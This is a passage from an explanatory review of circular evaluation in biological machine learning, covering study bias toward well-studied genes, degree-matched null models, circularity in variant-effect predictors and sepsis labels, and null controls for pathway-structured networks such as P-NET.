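If both the network and the answer key favour well-studied genes, a method can match the key just by returning hubs. *On the limits of active module identification* (Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues, 2021) tested this for methods that search an interaction network for a group of genes involved in a disease, usually guided by expression data. A graph explainer has a similar task when it looks for an important subgraph.

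Lazareva and colleagues ran the methods on widely used protein networks and on random networks with the same node degrees. For every method except DOMINO, the modules from the real networks were no more biologically meaningful than those from the random ones. They conclude that the methods learn mainly from node degrees and mostly fail to use the knowledge in the edges.

A module full of known disease genes is therefore not evidence that a method has used the recorded interactions, and the same must be true of a subgraph from an explainer. However, a method could return different genes on the two networks and still score the same on both. A measure of biological meaning that itself favours well-studied genes could also miss a real improvement.

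The 2026 comparison *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow* gives some support to that second worry. It included a version of the method ROBUST that corrects for study bias by adjusting edge weights. This version did worse in evaluations based on prior knowledge, which the paper takes as a sign that those evaluations are biased. That is plausible, but the correction may also have removed hubs that belonged in the modules.

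Expression data may be part of the reason real edges fail to help. Bertin, Hashir and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Gene Interaction Graphs as Prior Knowledge for Machine Learning Models*, predicted each gene's expression from its neighbours in a graph and found that randomly chosen neighbours did almost as well as curated ones. The relevant information appears to be spread over many genes.

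Path explanations have the same weakness. *MARS* (2024) describes a system that predicts how drugs act by following paths through a knowledge graph. It also reports a test on a version of the graph with swapped edges, in which each node kept its original number of edges. The standard performance measures hardly changed. If a model does about as well when most of the graph's edges are biologically meaningless, a sensible-looking path through the original graph may have little to do with the prediction.

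### False entries and entries that hold only in some settings

The arithmetic so far has assumed that everything in the catalogue is true. If a share f of the irrelevant genes is also listed, then

observed precision = c × p + f × (1 − p).

False entries spread evenly over genes do little harm. With c at 40% and f at 5%, explainers with true precisions of 90% and 60% score 36.5% and 26%, so they are still ranked correctly. But false entries are probably more common among well-studied genes, since every additional experiment on a protein is another chance of a false positive. If B's 20 wrong answers are also well studied and a fifth of them are listed by mistake, four errors count as successes and B's score rises from 48% to 56%.

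A pathway catalogue can be checked by using it to make predictions. If protein X activates Y in a pathway, and Y switches on gene Z, then disabling X should lower Z. A 2022 study of Reactome compared predictions of this kind with published experimental observations. API Evangelist's *New Paper published in Database (Oxford)* (2022), which reposts Reactome's notice of the study, presents it as a demonstration of the pathways' usefulness. This test is more demanding than checking whether a paper supports each entry, because a prediction can fail even if every step has support. But it is a limited measure of accuracy, because a failed prediction may come from a false step, a missing parallel route, or an experiment in a type of cell where the pathway is inactive. Published observations are also most plentiful for well-studied proteins, so the least complete parts of the catalogue are tested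 least.

A true entry may also be undetectable in the data a model receives. Haynes and colleagues took disease–gene links with at least ten publications each and looked for them in expression data from 619 studies of 104 conditions. Only 19.5% of the links showed a significant difference in expression. The correlation between the number of publications and the strength of the expression evidence was −0.003, although leaving out links with fewer than ten papers makes a correlation harder to detect.

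This does not make the other 80% false. Haynes and colleagues themselves mention BRCA1, whose role in breast cancer comes from inherited mutations. An expression model never receives those mutations as input.

### Comparing like with like

A degree-matched comparison asks whether an explainer finds more listed genes than one would expect from genes of the same prominence. For each gene in the explanation, the researcher draws a random gene of similar degree, scores the resulting set against the answer key, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. Then

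z = (observed hits − mean hits of the matched sets) / their standard deviation,

p = (number of matched sets with at least as many hits + 1) / 1,001.

*Peroxisomal interactome mapping enables network-based modelling of function and disease* (2026) used this calculation to judge whether disease proteins cluster in a network. The same method works equally well for hits on a list, and the researcher can match on publication counts instead of degree.

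Matching can restore the right order in the earlier example. Suppose the background is 20,000 genes, 1,000 of them well studied, and the well-studied group includes all 50 of B's genes and 20 of A's.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on the list | 18 | 24 |
| Hits expected from random genes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Enrichment over random genes | 180-fold | 240-fold |
| Hits expected from matched genes | 0.65 | 1.6 |
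| Enrichment over matched genes | 28-fold | 15-fold |

The most-studied genes are hard to match because few other genes have been studied as much. Schaefer and colleagues sometimes had to accept comparison proteins whose bait counts differed by up to 250. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) avoids matching by fitting a straight line to genes' importance scores against the logarithm of their degree, then re-ranking the genes by their residuals. This removes only the part of degree's effect that is linear in log degree.

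Another option is to rewire the network, as Kendiukhov did with the TRRUST catalogue. The software picks two edges, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, unless this would duplicate an edge or connect a gene to itself. *Protein–protein interaction network architecture of human polygenic traits* attempts ten swaps for every edge in the network. To test an explainer, the researcher would retrain the model on the rewired network, run the explainer again and score it against the unchanged answer key to see how much agreement remains without the real interactions.

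Stratified reporting is simpler. The researcher divides the genes by publication count or degree and gives a score for each group. In the example, A recovers 45% of the listed genes in each group, while B recovers 75% of the well-studied ones and none of the little-studied ones, a difference that an overall score would hide. But the little-studied group has only eight listed genes, so A's 45% there rests on three or four hits, and in many real disease lists the group would be nearly empty. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, recommend breakdowns by degree, novelty and data source, but note that these can reveal a bias, not remove it.

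### Some hubs deserve their rank

A good objection to all these corrections is that researchers may study certain genes heavily because those genes matter. Matching on degree or publications would then remove real signal along with the bias.

The evidence for this is fairly strong. *Explainable deep learning framework for cancer therapeutic target prioritization leveraging PPI centrality* (2025) compared degree with results from DepMap, a project that disables genes one at a time in cancer cell lines and measures whether the cells survive. Genes with more partners were more often essential, with a rank correlation of −0.357 between degree and DepMap score (lower scores mean greater essentiality). DepMap's measurements do not depend on how many papers have been written about a gene. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and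 colleagues, 2026) found that the 500 most-studied genes have changed less over evolution than a sample of little-studied ones, which suggests that mutations in them do more harm. The typical expression of the most-studied genes was also about four times as high.

But the most-studied genes receive far more attention than their importance explains. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that these genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to tolerate mutations poorly or to appear in genome-wide studies of disease, yet they receive 13 times the attention. A gene that every cell needs also doesn't necessarily cause a particular disease, so it may be a poor explanation of why one patient has breast cancer and another has arthritis.

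It therefore makes sense to report the matched and unmatched scores together. Agreement that survives matching is evidence of something specific to the disease, but if the agreement disappears, it is unclear whether the genes are important in general or just well studied. The same question arises for TP53 in the pathway-structured network P-NET.

Matching can also give a faithful explainer a poor score. Allemailem and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may still emphasise hubs, and should if the model relies on them, as the model in *MARS* seems to. A poor matched score would then reflect a fault in the model. Retraining on a rewired network helps to show whether the fault lies in the model or the explainer. If the predictions stay as accurate as before, the model did not need the real edges, and an explainer that returned hubs may have described it correctly.

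## What makes a benchmark circular

An explainer that favours well-studied genes can score well against a catalogue of known biology just because biologists chose to study those genes. Scoring well is even easier if facts from the catalogue have already reached the model, the labels or the explainer, because part of the agreement then comes from comparing the catalogue with itself.

### Agreement that a bad explainer would also reach

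By Bayes' rule, the value of agreement depends on how many times more often good explainers agree with the answer key than bad ones do. Suppose a researcher thinks an explainer is as likely to be good as bad. On one benchmark, good explainers agree with the key 60% of the time and bad ones 10%. The ratio is 6, so agreement raises the probability that the explainer is good from 50% to about 86%. On another benchmark, the developers built the key's pathways into the model, so almost any explainer returns them. Good explainers agree 90% of the time and bad ones 85%. The ratio is about 1.06, so agreement raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%.

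A benchmark is circular to the extent that shared knowledge moves this ratio towards 1. The ratio can also be close to 1 for other reasons. For example, if the key is so noisy that good and bad explainers both fail to match it, the benchmark is weak but not circular. Shared knowledge can also leave the ratio unchanged, as when the model and the key both take their gene identifiers from Ensembl.

Failing a circular benchmark can be more informative than passing it. In the second case, 10% of good explainers and 15% of bad ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability that an explainer is good from 50% to 40%, while a pass raises it to only 51%. Such a benchmark can still help catch broken code. Ten passes would raise the probability to 64%, but only if the results were independent, which is unlikely when all ten answer keys draw on the same literature. Two independent passes on the first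 benchmark would raise it to 97%.

The ratio also depends on which bad explainers are considered. Almost any benchmark can distinguish a good explainer from one that ranks genes at random. It is harder to distinguish a good explainer from a bad one that someone might really have built, such as one that returns hubs or highly variable genes. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, makes a similar criticism of brain research. Rubinov calls an analysis circular if it accepts a model because the model passed a test it was almost certain to pass. Researchers typically do this by comparing a new hypothesis with a "strawman", a null model that leaves out what everyone already knows. Rubinov links this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that a result is poor evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of exposing the claim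 as false.

### Where shared knowledge gets in

| Entry point | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs or architecture | Developers wire a network according to Reactome, then count the Reactome pathways in its explanations. |
| The training labels | A model learns the breast cancer subtypes that PAM50 assigned, and its explainer ranks the PAM50 genes highly. |
| The explainer's search space or objective | Ma and colleagues trained a path-finder on examples built from DrugBank targets, then scored it on DrugMechDB, whose curators also used DrugBank. |
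| The judge | A language model that learned from the pathway literature grades how plausible an explanation is. |
| The choice of what to report | A team scores its explainer against five catalogues and publishes the best result. |
| Literature upstream of two databases | Two databases record the same paper's finding, and developers train on one database and test on the other. |

Selective reporting can greatly weaken the evidence from a benchmark even if every individual test is sound. Suppose good explainers agree with any one catalogue 60% of the time and bad ones 20%, a ratio of 3. If a team tries five catalogues and the results are independent, a bad explainer will agree with at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) and a good one 99% of the time. If the team publishes only an agreement, the ratio for that result falls to about 1.5. A reader who starts from even odds and knows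 that the team tried five catalogues should put the probability that the explainer is good at about 60%, while a reader who thinks it tried only one will put it at 75%.

Shared literature is probably the hardest of these to notice. The two databases have different names, formats and curators, so a search for duplicate entries may find nothing. Finding the overlap requires comparing the papers that the entries cite.

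A restricted search space, such as TESSERA's, is a less serious problem if the researchers also report how an unguided search through the same graph scores. An objective that rewards the expected answer is harder to correct for, because it also affects which available paths the explainer selects.

### Leakage, study bias, confirmation bias and double dipping

Data leakage means that a model receives information about its target that it would not have in real use. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives the example of predicting hospital deaths from all the data recorded up to the time of death. Such a model would do very well on almost any metric but have no clinical use. Leakage inflates a model's accuracy, while circularity inflates an explanation's score. Leakage can also lower that score, as with the tumour samples left on ice, where a faithful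 explanation of an accurate model scored zero.

The same review describes a more borderline case. A model may predict the final diagnosis from records that include the clinicians' first hypotheses. This is leakage, because the model mostly learns that doctors' final diagnoses tend to match their first hypotheses. The evaluation is also circular if the same doctors then approve the model's explanation because it names the signs that first made them suspicious. Their opinion has then shaped the input, the label and the judgement of the explanation.

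Study bias in a catalogue can raise scores even if no fact from the catalogue reaches the model. Researchers have tended to study highly expressed genes, so an explainer that favours such genes will score higher even on a model that learned only from expression data. The bias becomes part of a circle when the training data and the test data come from the same uneven research record, as when a model trained on a protein network is tested against a disease-gene list. Matching genes by publication count reduces the general advantage of well-studied genes, but it does not remove any specific facts that the two sources share.

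Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing whatever supports one's beliefs. A biologist who looks at fourteen enriched pathways and remembers only the three about cancer shows this bias, even if the benchmark is sound. But if a developer keeps adjusting an explainer until TP53 appears and then reports TP53 as a finding, the test is circular because the developer's belief determined the output.

"Double dipping" means using the same data to select something and then to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated the effect with brain scans. Volunteers viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between conditions, before splitting the scans into training and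 test halves. A classifier appeared to decode both the type of object and the volunteer's task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the task, but it was still about 75% for the type of object. They found at least one analysis with this kind of flaw in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008, though they do not think all 57 are wrong in their main claims.

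In double dipping, the two steps share noise, and new data will expose this because the noise will be different. If the steps share knowledge, the circularity persists in new data because the knowledge stays the same. A network wired according to Reactome, for example, will return Reactome pathways in every new group of patients, so replication makes the result look more solid without making it better evidence. Rubinov therefore separates circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, and estimates that the second kind has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

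Suppose a laboratory cuts 20,000 genes down to 2,000 before training. If it uses the test samples to choose the genes that differ most between tumour and healthy tissue, it is double dipping, and fresh samples would reveal the problem. Fresh samples would not reveal the bias introduced by choosing genes because a cancer database lists them. Using the 2,000 genes as the background for comparison corrects for some of the advantage this choice creates, but not for the database's influence on which of them have the most reliable measurements or the best-known relationships.

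### Variant-effect predictors and their two types of circularity

Geneticists ran into circularity when they compared tools that predict whether a missense variant, a change of one DNA letter that replaces one amino acid in a protein, causes disease. Many of these tools learn from databases of variants that experts have labelled harmful or neutral, and evaluators test them on variants from similar databases. In *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) studied ten tools on five datasets and found two types of circularity.

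In type 1 circularity, the same variant occurs in both the training and the evaluation data, so a tool may have memorised the label. In type 2, the two datasets contain different variants of the same protein. If the training data include thirty variants of a gene, all harmful, a tool can correctly label another harmful variant by recognising the gene, without any information about what the new amino acid does to the protein.

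This shortcut works very well. *Beware of circularity*, which assesses ten tools, reports that most proteins in the databases have variants with only one label. A rule that copied the label of the nearest known variant on the genome outperformed all the state-of-the-art tools. One of them, FatHMM-W, owed most of its performance to the labels of neighbouring variants. Grimm and colleagues warn that an evaluation that ignores circularity may rank the affected tools first, even above optimised combinations of several tools.

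A direct check for type 2 circularity is to compare a tool's performance on proteins whose variants all have the same label with its performance on proteins whose variants have both labels. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* did this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. FATHMM scored 0.327 on the single-label proteins and 0.183 on the mixed ones. MetaLR fell from 0.221 to 0.187. VariPred, the paper's own tool, scored highest on the mixed proteins, at 0.466. The two test sets come from different databases, so a drop as small as MetaLR's may only mean that the mixed set is harder.

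Later evaluators dealt with type 1 circularity mainly by using newer variants. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* retested tools on variants released in the public database ClinVar after the tools' training data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* found that overlap with the training data raised the scores of all seven tools it examined and changed their ranking. To avoid this overlap, evaluators need to know what a tool was trained on. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* could not fully check REVEL or FATHMM because licensing prevents their developers from disclosing training variants.

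Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, tested 60 predictors on 10,456 variants. They used only variants that entered the databases after a cut-off in autumn 2021, and dropped any that affected the same amino acid position as an older labelled variant. Even so, a crude baseline that gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's older variants labelled harmful, reached an AUROC of 0.74. This was about as good as the best measure based on how little a DNA position has changed during evolution. A date cut-off can therefore remove type 1 circularity without removing type 2.

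They then built a subset of 2,140 variants with equal numbers of harmful and benign variants in each gene. Many of the predictors did worse on it, but those that had never trained on disease labels did not. This is good evidence that the others had partly learned which genes have harmful labels. However, some genes really do tolerate mutations less well than others, and the balanced subset hides that difference too. Rastogi and colleagues warn that circularity can also arise if laboratories consult these predictors when they classify a variant, because a predictor's output can then influence the label that evaluators later use to test it.

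These papers are about predictions rather than explanations, but both types have counterparts in tests of explainers. If an answer key lists a protein as a drug's target, developers can delete the edge between them from the training graph. The graph may still contain hundreds of other facts about the protein, and an explainer that favours well-documented proteins will still find that protein.

### Features that define the label

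Some benchmarks are circular because of how their labels are defined. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect or confirm an infection and the patient's score on the SOFA scale of organ dysfunction rises by at least two points. SOFA adds up scores for six organ systems, each based on fixed thresholds. The liver score depends only on bilirubin in the blood. It starts at 0 and rises to 1, 2, 3 and 4 as bilirubin passes 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 milligrams per decilitre.

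*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) cites a review of 22 machine-learning studies of sepsis. All but one of the studies used rules of this kind to create the labels, and the datasets also contained the measurements the rules depend on. A model can then score almost perfectly by reconstructing the rule.

They propose a formal test for such features. It uses a generalized additive model, which predicts the label as a sum of separate curves,

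f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

with one flexible curve for each feature. The fit is

D² = 1 − (deviance of the model / deviance of a constant prediction),

where deviance measures how far a model falls short of a perfect fit. D² is 0 for a model no better than a constant and 1 for a perfect one. The test has two steps:

1. Fit models to different combinations of candidate features, and find the simplest one whose D² is close to 1.
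2. Add the remaining features. If their curves become flat at zero, the features from the first step define the label.

The second step, called nullification, separates defining features from those that are merely strong predictors. Several other blood measurements help predict the liver score when bilirubin is missing but contribute nothing when it is included.

*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) extends the test to the full definition of sepsis. Both papers use data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim.

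| Label | Defining features found | Fit with them | Fit without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

The last row also shows that the test can miss part of a label's written definition, because it finds only what determines the label in a particular dataset. The definition of sepsis requires a high SOFA score as well as an infection, but the test nullified SOFA. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so infection alone nearly always determined the label in this hospital.

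The test also works on a trained model without access to its training data, by treating the model's predictions as labels. A neural network given bilirubin predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When Hagmann and colleagues withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted 0 for 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%. They conclude that it had learned only the known definition. However, a network trained without bilirubin also reached just 76%, about the accuracy of always predicting 0. The data may have contained little else that could predict the exact score.

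Circularity from labels can be partial. Hagmann and Riezler also studied patent search, where a rule labeled an older patent relevant to a new one if the inventor or an examiner had cited it, or if both belonged to the same patent family. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.9% for a network given none of this information, 83% for one given the inventor's citations, and 100% for one given all three kinds of information.

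Hagmann and colleagues distinguish defining features from leaks. Bilirubin is a proper input, since a doctor may use it to diagnose a patient, but the benchmark becomes circular when bilirubin is also used to create the label. A shortcut, such as the machine used for a scan when a hospital scans sicker patients on a different one, differs from a defining feature because it has no legitimate connection with the disease and other features usually still contribute alongside it.

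For benchmarks of explainers, the test covers only circularity that arises through the labels. It also requires a short list of candidate features, because it tries every combination of them. Five features give 31 combinations, but the 50 genes of PAM50 would give about 10¹⁵. One could still fit the 50 genes as a single group and check whether all the other features become flat.

### The defence that all science works this way

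One might object that this standard would rule out ordinary science, since researchers routinely test new claims against accepted ones, and a result that fits nothing else we know is usually a mistake. Coherentists in the theory of knowledge go further and argue that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If they are right, an explanation gains some support from fitting the catalogues even if it isn't fully independent of them.

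The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who compared coherent beliefs to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are so many false stories they could have told that their agreement is unlikely unless the story is true. Let A be the claim that a gene matters in a disease, E₁ the catalogue's entry for it and E₂ its appearance in an explanation. The two are independent witnesses if

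P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

In other words, once we know whether the gene matters, the catalogue entry tells us nothing more about whether the explanation will include it.

Suppose the catalogue and the explanation each name a gene 60% of the time if it matters and 10% of the time if it does not. If the gene starts with a 50% chance of mattering and the catalogue names it, the probability rises to 86%. If an independent explanation also names it, the probability rises to 97%. If the explanation always copies the catalogue, the probability stays at 86%. If it copies half the time and is otherwise independent, the probability is 90%, so their agreement still adds evidence, but less than if the explanation were fully independent.

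The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Erik Olsson that if witnesses' reports are independent in the sense above, and each is worthless by itself, their agreement adds nothing. Coherence can therefore only strengthen evidence that already exists. Some coherentists, including the philosopher Paul Thagard, reject this use of probability. Thagard defines coherence through explanation. In his account, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains and competes with other hypotheses that explain the same evidence.

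Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that the right kind of coherence, which involves describing mechanisms, leads to at least approximate truth. This is a better defence of biological benchmarks than agreement alone. A path that explains both why a drug lowers blood pressure and why it causes a cough gains support from both facts. But Thagard's theory also gives observations some credibility of their own, so coherence alone cannot justify a system of beliefs. When a model returns the pathways its developers put in, it adds no new observation, and the catalogue of pathways explains no more than it did before.

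The philosopher Hasok Chang gives perhaps the most persuasive defence in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of the thermometer. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter seems to require a thermometer that already works. Scientists escaped this circle by starting with an imperfect standard, the human sense of hot and cold, and using each standard to build a better one that could correct it. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. In the 19th century, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type and found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. This counted against mercury as a standard even though nobody knew the true temperature.

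Biology's catalogues can improve in the same way. A model may suggest a gene that the catalogue lacks, a laboratory may test it, and the curators may add it. The thermometers improved because a disagreement could count against the old standard as well as the new instrument. A benchmark that treats every mismatch as the explainer's error cannot reveal errors or gaps in the catalogue. If the model was built from the catalogue, there may also be few mismatches to learn from.

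### When reuse is harmless and when it empties the test

Whether reuse matters depends on the claim being tested. In the network that predicts the liver score, bilirubin is a good positive control for testing whether an explainer correctly identifies what the network uses, much as ERBB2 is for HER2-positive tumours. The researchers have shown by withholding bilirubin that the network depends on it, so an explainer that ranks it thirtieth has failed. But a top rank for bilirubin is not evidence that the network has discovered something about liver failure, because bilirubin would rank first even if the network had learned nothing beyond the rule.

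Reuse is also fairly harmless when it gives every explainer the same small advantage and the researchers measure that advantage. Limiting all explainers to the proteins in one graph makes chance hits more common, but researchers can measure the increase with a random baseline on the same graph. If the baseline scores about as well as the best explainer, the test doesn't show that any explainer does better than chance.

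A ranking of several explainers can still be valid when the model is somewhat circular, since they all explain the same model, unless the shared knowledge favours one of them. The use of DrugMechDB scores in developing DBR-X may have given it such an advantage.

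## Circularity in neural networks built from pathway databases

A pathway-structured network is a neural network whose nodes and connections copy a pathway database. Each hidden node stands for a gene or a pathway, whereas the hidden nodes of an ordinary network have no biological meaning. Developers can therefore rank the nodes by importance and interpret the ranking biologically. But if researchers judge the ranking by how familiar its pathways look, they are testing it against the same knowledge that was used to build the model.

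### From a database to a network

An early network of this kind, DCell, assigned the subsystems of the Gene Ontology to neurons and predicted the growth of yeast cells from their genes. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* describes DCell as widely regarded as foundational, though it was not the first network with biologically based connections. P-NET, which uses Reactome, is one of the most prominent networks in cancer research. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on tumours from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to distinguish primary tumours (680) from advanced ones that had become resistant to hormone treatment (333).

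P-NET receives three inputs for each gene: whether it is mutated, whether the tumour has many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost it. These feed into a single node for the gene. The gene's node connects only to Reactome pathways that contain the gene, and those connect to broader pathways through five layers. If x holds the outputs of one layer, the outputs of the next are

y = tanh((M ∘ W)ᵀ x + b).

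W contains the adjustable weights and b the adjustable offsets. M is a mask, a table with a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else, and ∘ multiplies W and M entry by entry. Training never changes M, so a connection that Reactome lacks stays at zero. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million.

The database does not determine all of the network's wiring. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of 86 papers, notes that some branches of Reactome have fewer levels than others. P-NET fills the gaps with dummy nodes, while other networks let connections skip a layer.

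Knowledge-primed networks, an earlier design, have nodes for single proteins instead of whole pathways. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) connected the expression of each gene to the transcription factors that regulate it, those factors to signalling proteins, and the signalling proteins to a receptor on the cell surface. They trained one such network to predict whether a T cell's receptor had been stimulated.

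To score P-NET's nodes, Elmarakeby and colleagues used the explainer DeepLIFT. It compares the network's output t for a tumour with its output t₀ for a reference input, and divides the difference among the n nodes of a layer:

t − t₀ = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ.

A node's importance is the absolute value of its C, summed over the test samples. Because heavily annotated nodes tend to score higher, Elmarakeby and colleagues divided a node's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the mean. The androgen receptor gene AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53 ranked near the top. All four are known drivers of prostate cancer, and the researchers write that P-NET "rediscovered" them.

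### Why a familiar pathway is weak evidence

Every pathway node in P-NET is named after a Reactome pathway before training begins. A ranking of these nodes is therefore a list of Reactome pathways even if the network has learned nothing. Reactome has many entries on cell division, DNA repair and growth signals, so a random list will often include a few that seem relevant to cancer.

A node's name also may not describe what the node measures. A node called "apoptosis" receives signals only from genes that Reactome assigns to apoptosis, but nothing in training requires it to measure how active apoptosis is. Suppose two groups of patients differ only in how often TP53 is mutated. Apart from any direct contribution, the TP53 signal can reach the output only through pathways that contain TP53, so some of those pathways will become important. A reader would see a disturbed pathway, although only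 one of its genes differs between the groups.

A protein's position in the network can also be enough to produce a result that matches known biology. In the T cell network, the protein ZAP70 and the T cell receptor sit at the top, where all the signals converge. Fortelny and Bock found that both received the highest possible weight on the real data and on artificial data that contained no information about T cells. ZAP70 is well known to be central to T cell signalling, but its weight would have been the same whatever the cells were doing.

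In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), P-NET's developers use known pathways as validation. They trained a new version to predict which cancer cell lines have a mutated TP53 gene, a task they chose because its biology is well documented. The top three genes were MDM2, CDKN1A and BAX, all closely tied to p53, the protein that TP53 encodes. The top pathways included "p53-Dependent G1 DNA Damage Response" and "Transcriptional Regulation by TP53". The developers call this a "remarkable alignment" with established knowledge.

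The gene result is a reasonable positive control, because p53 switches CDKN1A on and a p53 mutation would change its expression. The pathway result adds much less. Reactome places genes like CDKN1A in its p53 pathways, so if these genes matter to the prediction, their signal has to pass through nodes with p53 in the name. The third most important pathway in the lowest layer was "Trafficking of AMPA receptors", a process at the junctions between nerve cells. Its score was also highly significant (p < 0.0001), but it is not mentioned in the discussion of the results.

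### Retraining P-NET with the signal removed

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested how much of P-NET's ranking comes from the data. They first retrained the network 50 times on the same 1,013 patients, changing only the random starting weights. The copies predicted about as well as the original, and many nodes kept similar scores, but a considerable number did not. In each of the two highest layers, the node ranked first in the published network was second in the retrained ones. DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was far less stable, with correlations between the scores of two copies ranging from −0.98 to 0.98.

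Averaging over many copies reduces this randomness but cannot remove a bias that all the copies share. To measure the bias, Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran two null controls. The first, which Fortelny and Bock had introduced for knowledge-primed networks, replaced patients' data with artificial inputs in which every gene was mutated and amplified in every metastatic tumour and normal in every primary one. All genes then predicted the label perfectly, so any difference between nodes had to come from the wiring. The second control kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random, which left nothing real to learn. Networks retrained on these random labels did no better than chance on new patients.

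| Training data | Genetic inputs | Labels | What can make a node score highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Real | Real | A link with metastasis, frequent mutation, position in the network |
| Equal inputs | Every gene equally informative | Real | Position in the network |
| Shuffled labels | Real | Random | Frequent mutation, position in the network, chance patterns |

In both controls, some nodes scored much higher than others, and they were largely the same nodes in every copy. A reproducible score therefore does not prove that a node matters to the disease. With shuffled labels, the scores were about as large as the real ones and had a correlation of 0.48 with them. With equal inputs, the correlation was 0.25. The top nodes scored much higher on real data than on these artificial inputs, but many lower-ranked nodes scored as high or higher on the artificial inputs.

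A node's importance was closely related to two measures of its position in the network: reachability, which counts the nodes whose signals can reach it, and betweenness, which reflects how many of the shortest routes through the network pass through it. Importance was less closely related to the number of direct connections. P-NET's built-in adjustment considers only direct connections, which explains why it had not removed the bias.

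Among 25 models of this type, Esser-Skala and Fortelny found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and only one, DTox, whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

### AR, TP53 and the defence of the correction

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then corrected the scores by subtracting each node's average score under shuffled labels from its average score on the real data. AR's score stayed strongly positive, as did that of MDM4, a less familiar gene that Elmarakeby and colleagues had followed up in the laboratory. TP53's score became negative, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny take to mean that its importance came from its place in the network.

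The shuffled-label control does not fully support this conclusion about TP53. The tumours with shuffled labels still have their real mutations, and a frequently mutated gene gives a network more variation to fit than a rarely mutated one. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) found that P-NET ranked a simulated gene with no link to the label higher the more often it was mutated, although its scores were close to zero. TP53 may therefore score highly under shuffled labels partly because it is mutated in so many tumours.

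The result of the subtraction also depends on how a gene ranks against other genes, because Esser-Skala and Fortelny first rescaled the scores to give every network the same overall distribution. If TP53 ranked first under shuffled labels and third under real ones, behind AR and another gene, its corrected score would be negative even if TP53 mutations helped to predict metastasis.

They defend the correction partly by appealing to known biology. They argue that AR deserves its high score because many publications support its role in prostate cancer, and that TP53 is a multifunctional gene known to bias computational analyses. But Elmarakeby and colleagues had cited the literature to support TP53's high rank, as a known driver associated with metastatic disease. If publications can support both ranking TP53 highly and demoting it, they cannot show whether the correction works.

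A second argument, which does not rely on the literature, comes from comparing cancers. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used another collection of tumours to train P-NET separately to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This is good evidence that something common to all four networks had inflated the raw scores. It is weaker evidence that the corrected scores are right, because subtracting one noisy set of scores from another also lowers correlations, and different cancers may spread by some of the same mechanisms. One could split the patients with a single cancer into two halves and check whether the corrected scores agree.

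### Networks with randomised pathways

Shuffling the labels shows what a network's scores look like when there is nothing to learn. Researchers can test whether the biological wiring matters by keeping the data and scrambling the pathways. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 published models in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They randomly reassigned genes to pathways but kept the number of genes in each pathway, so the scrambled network had as few connections as the original. They then trained both versions on 20 random splits of the data.

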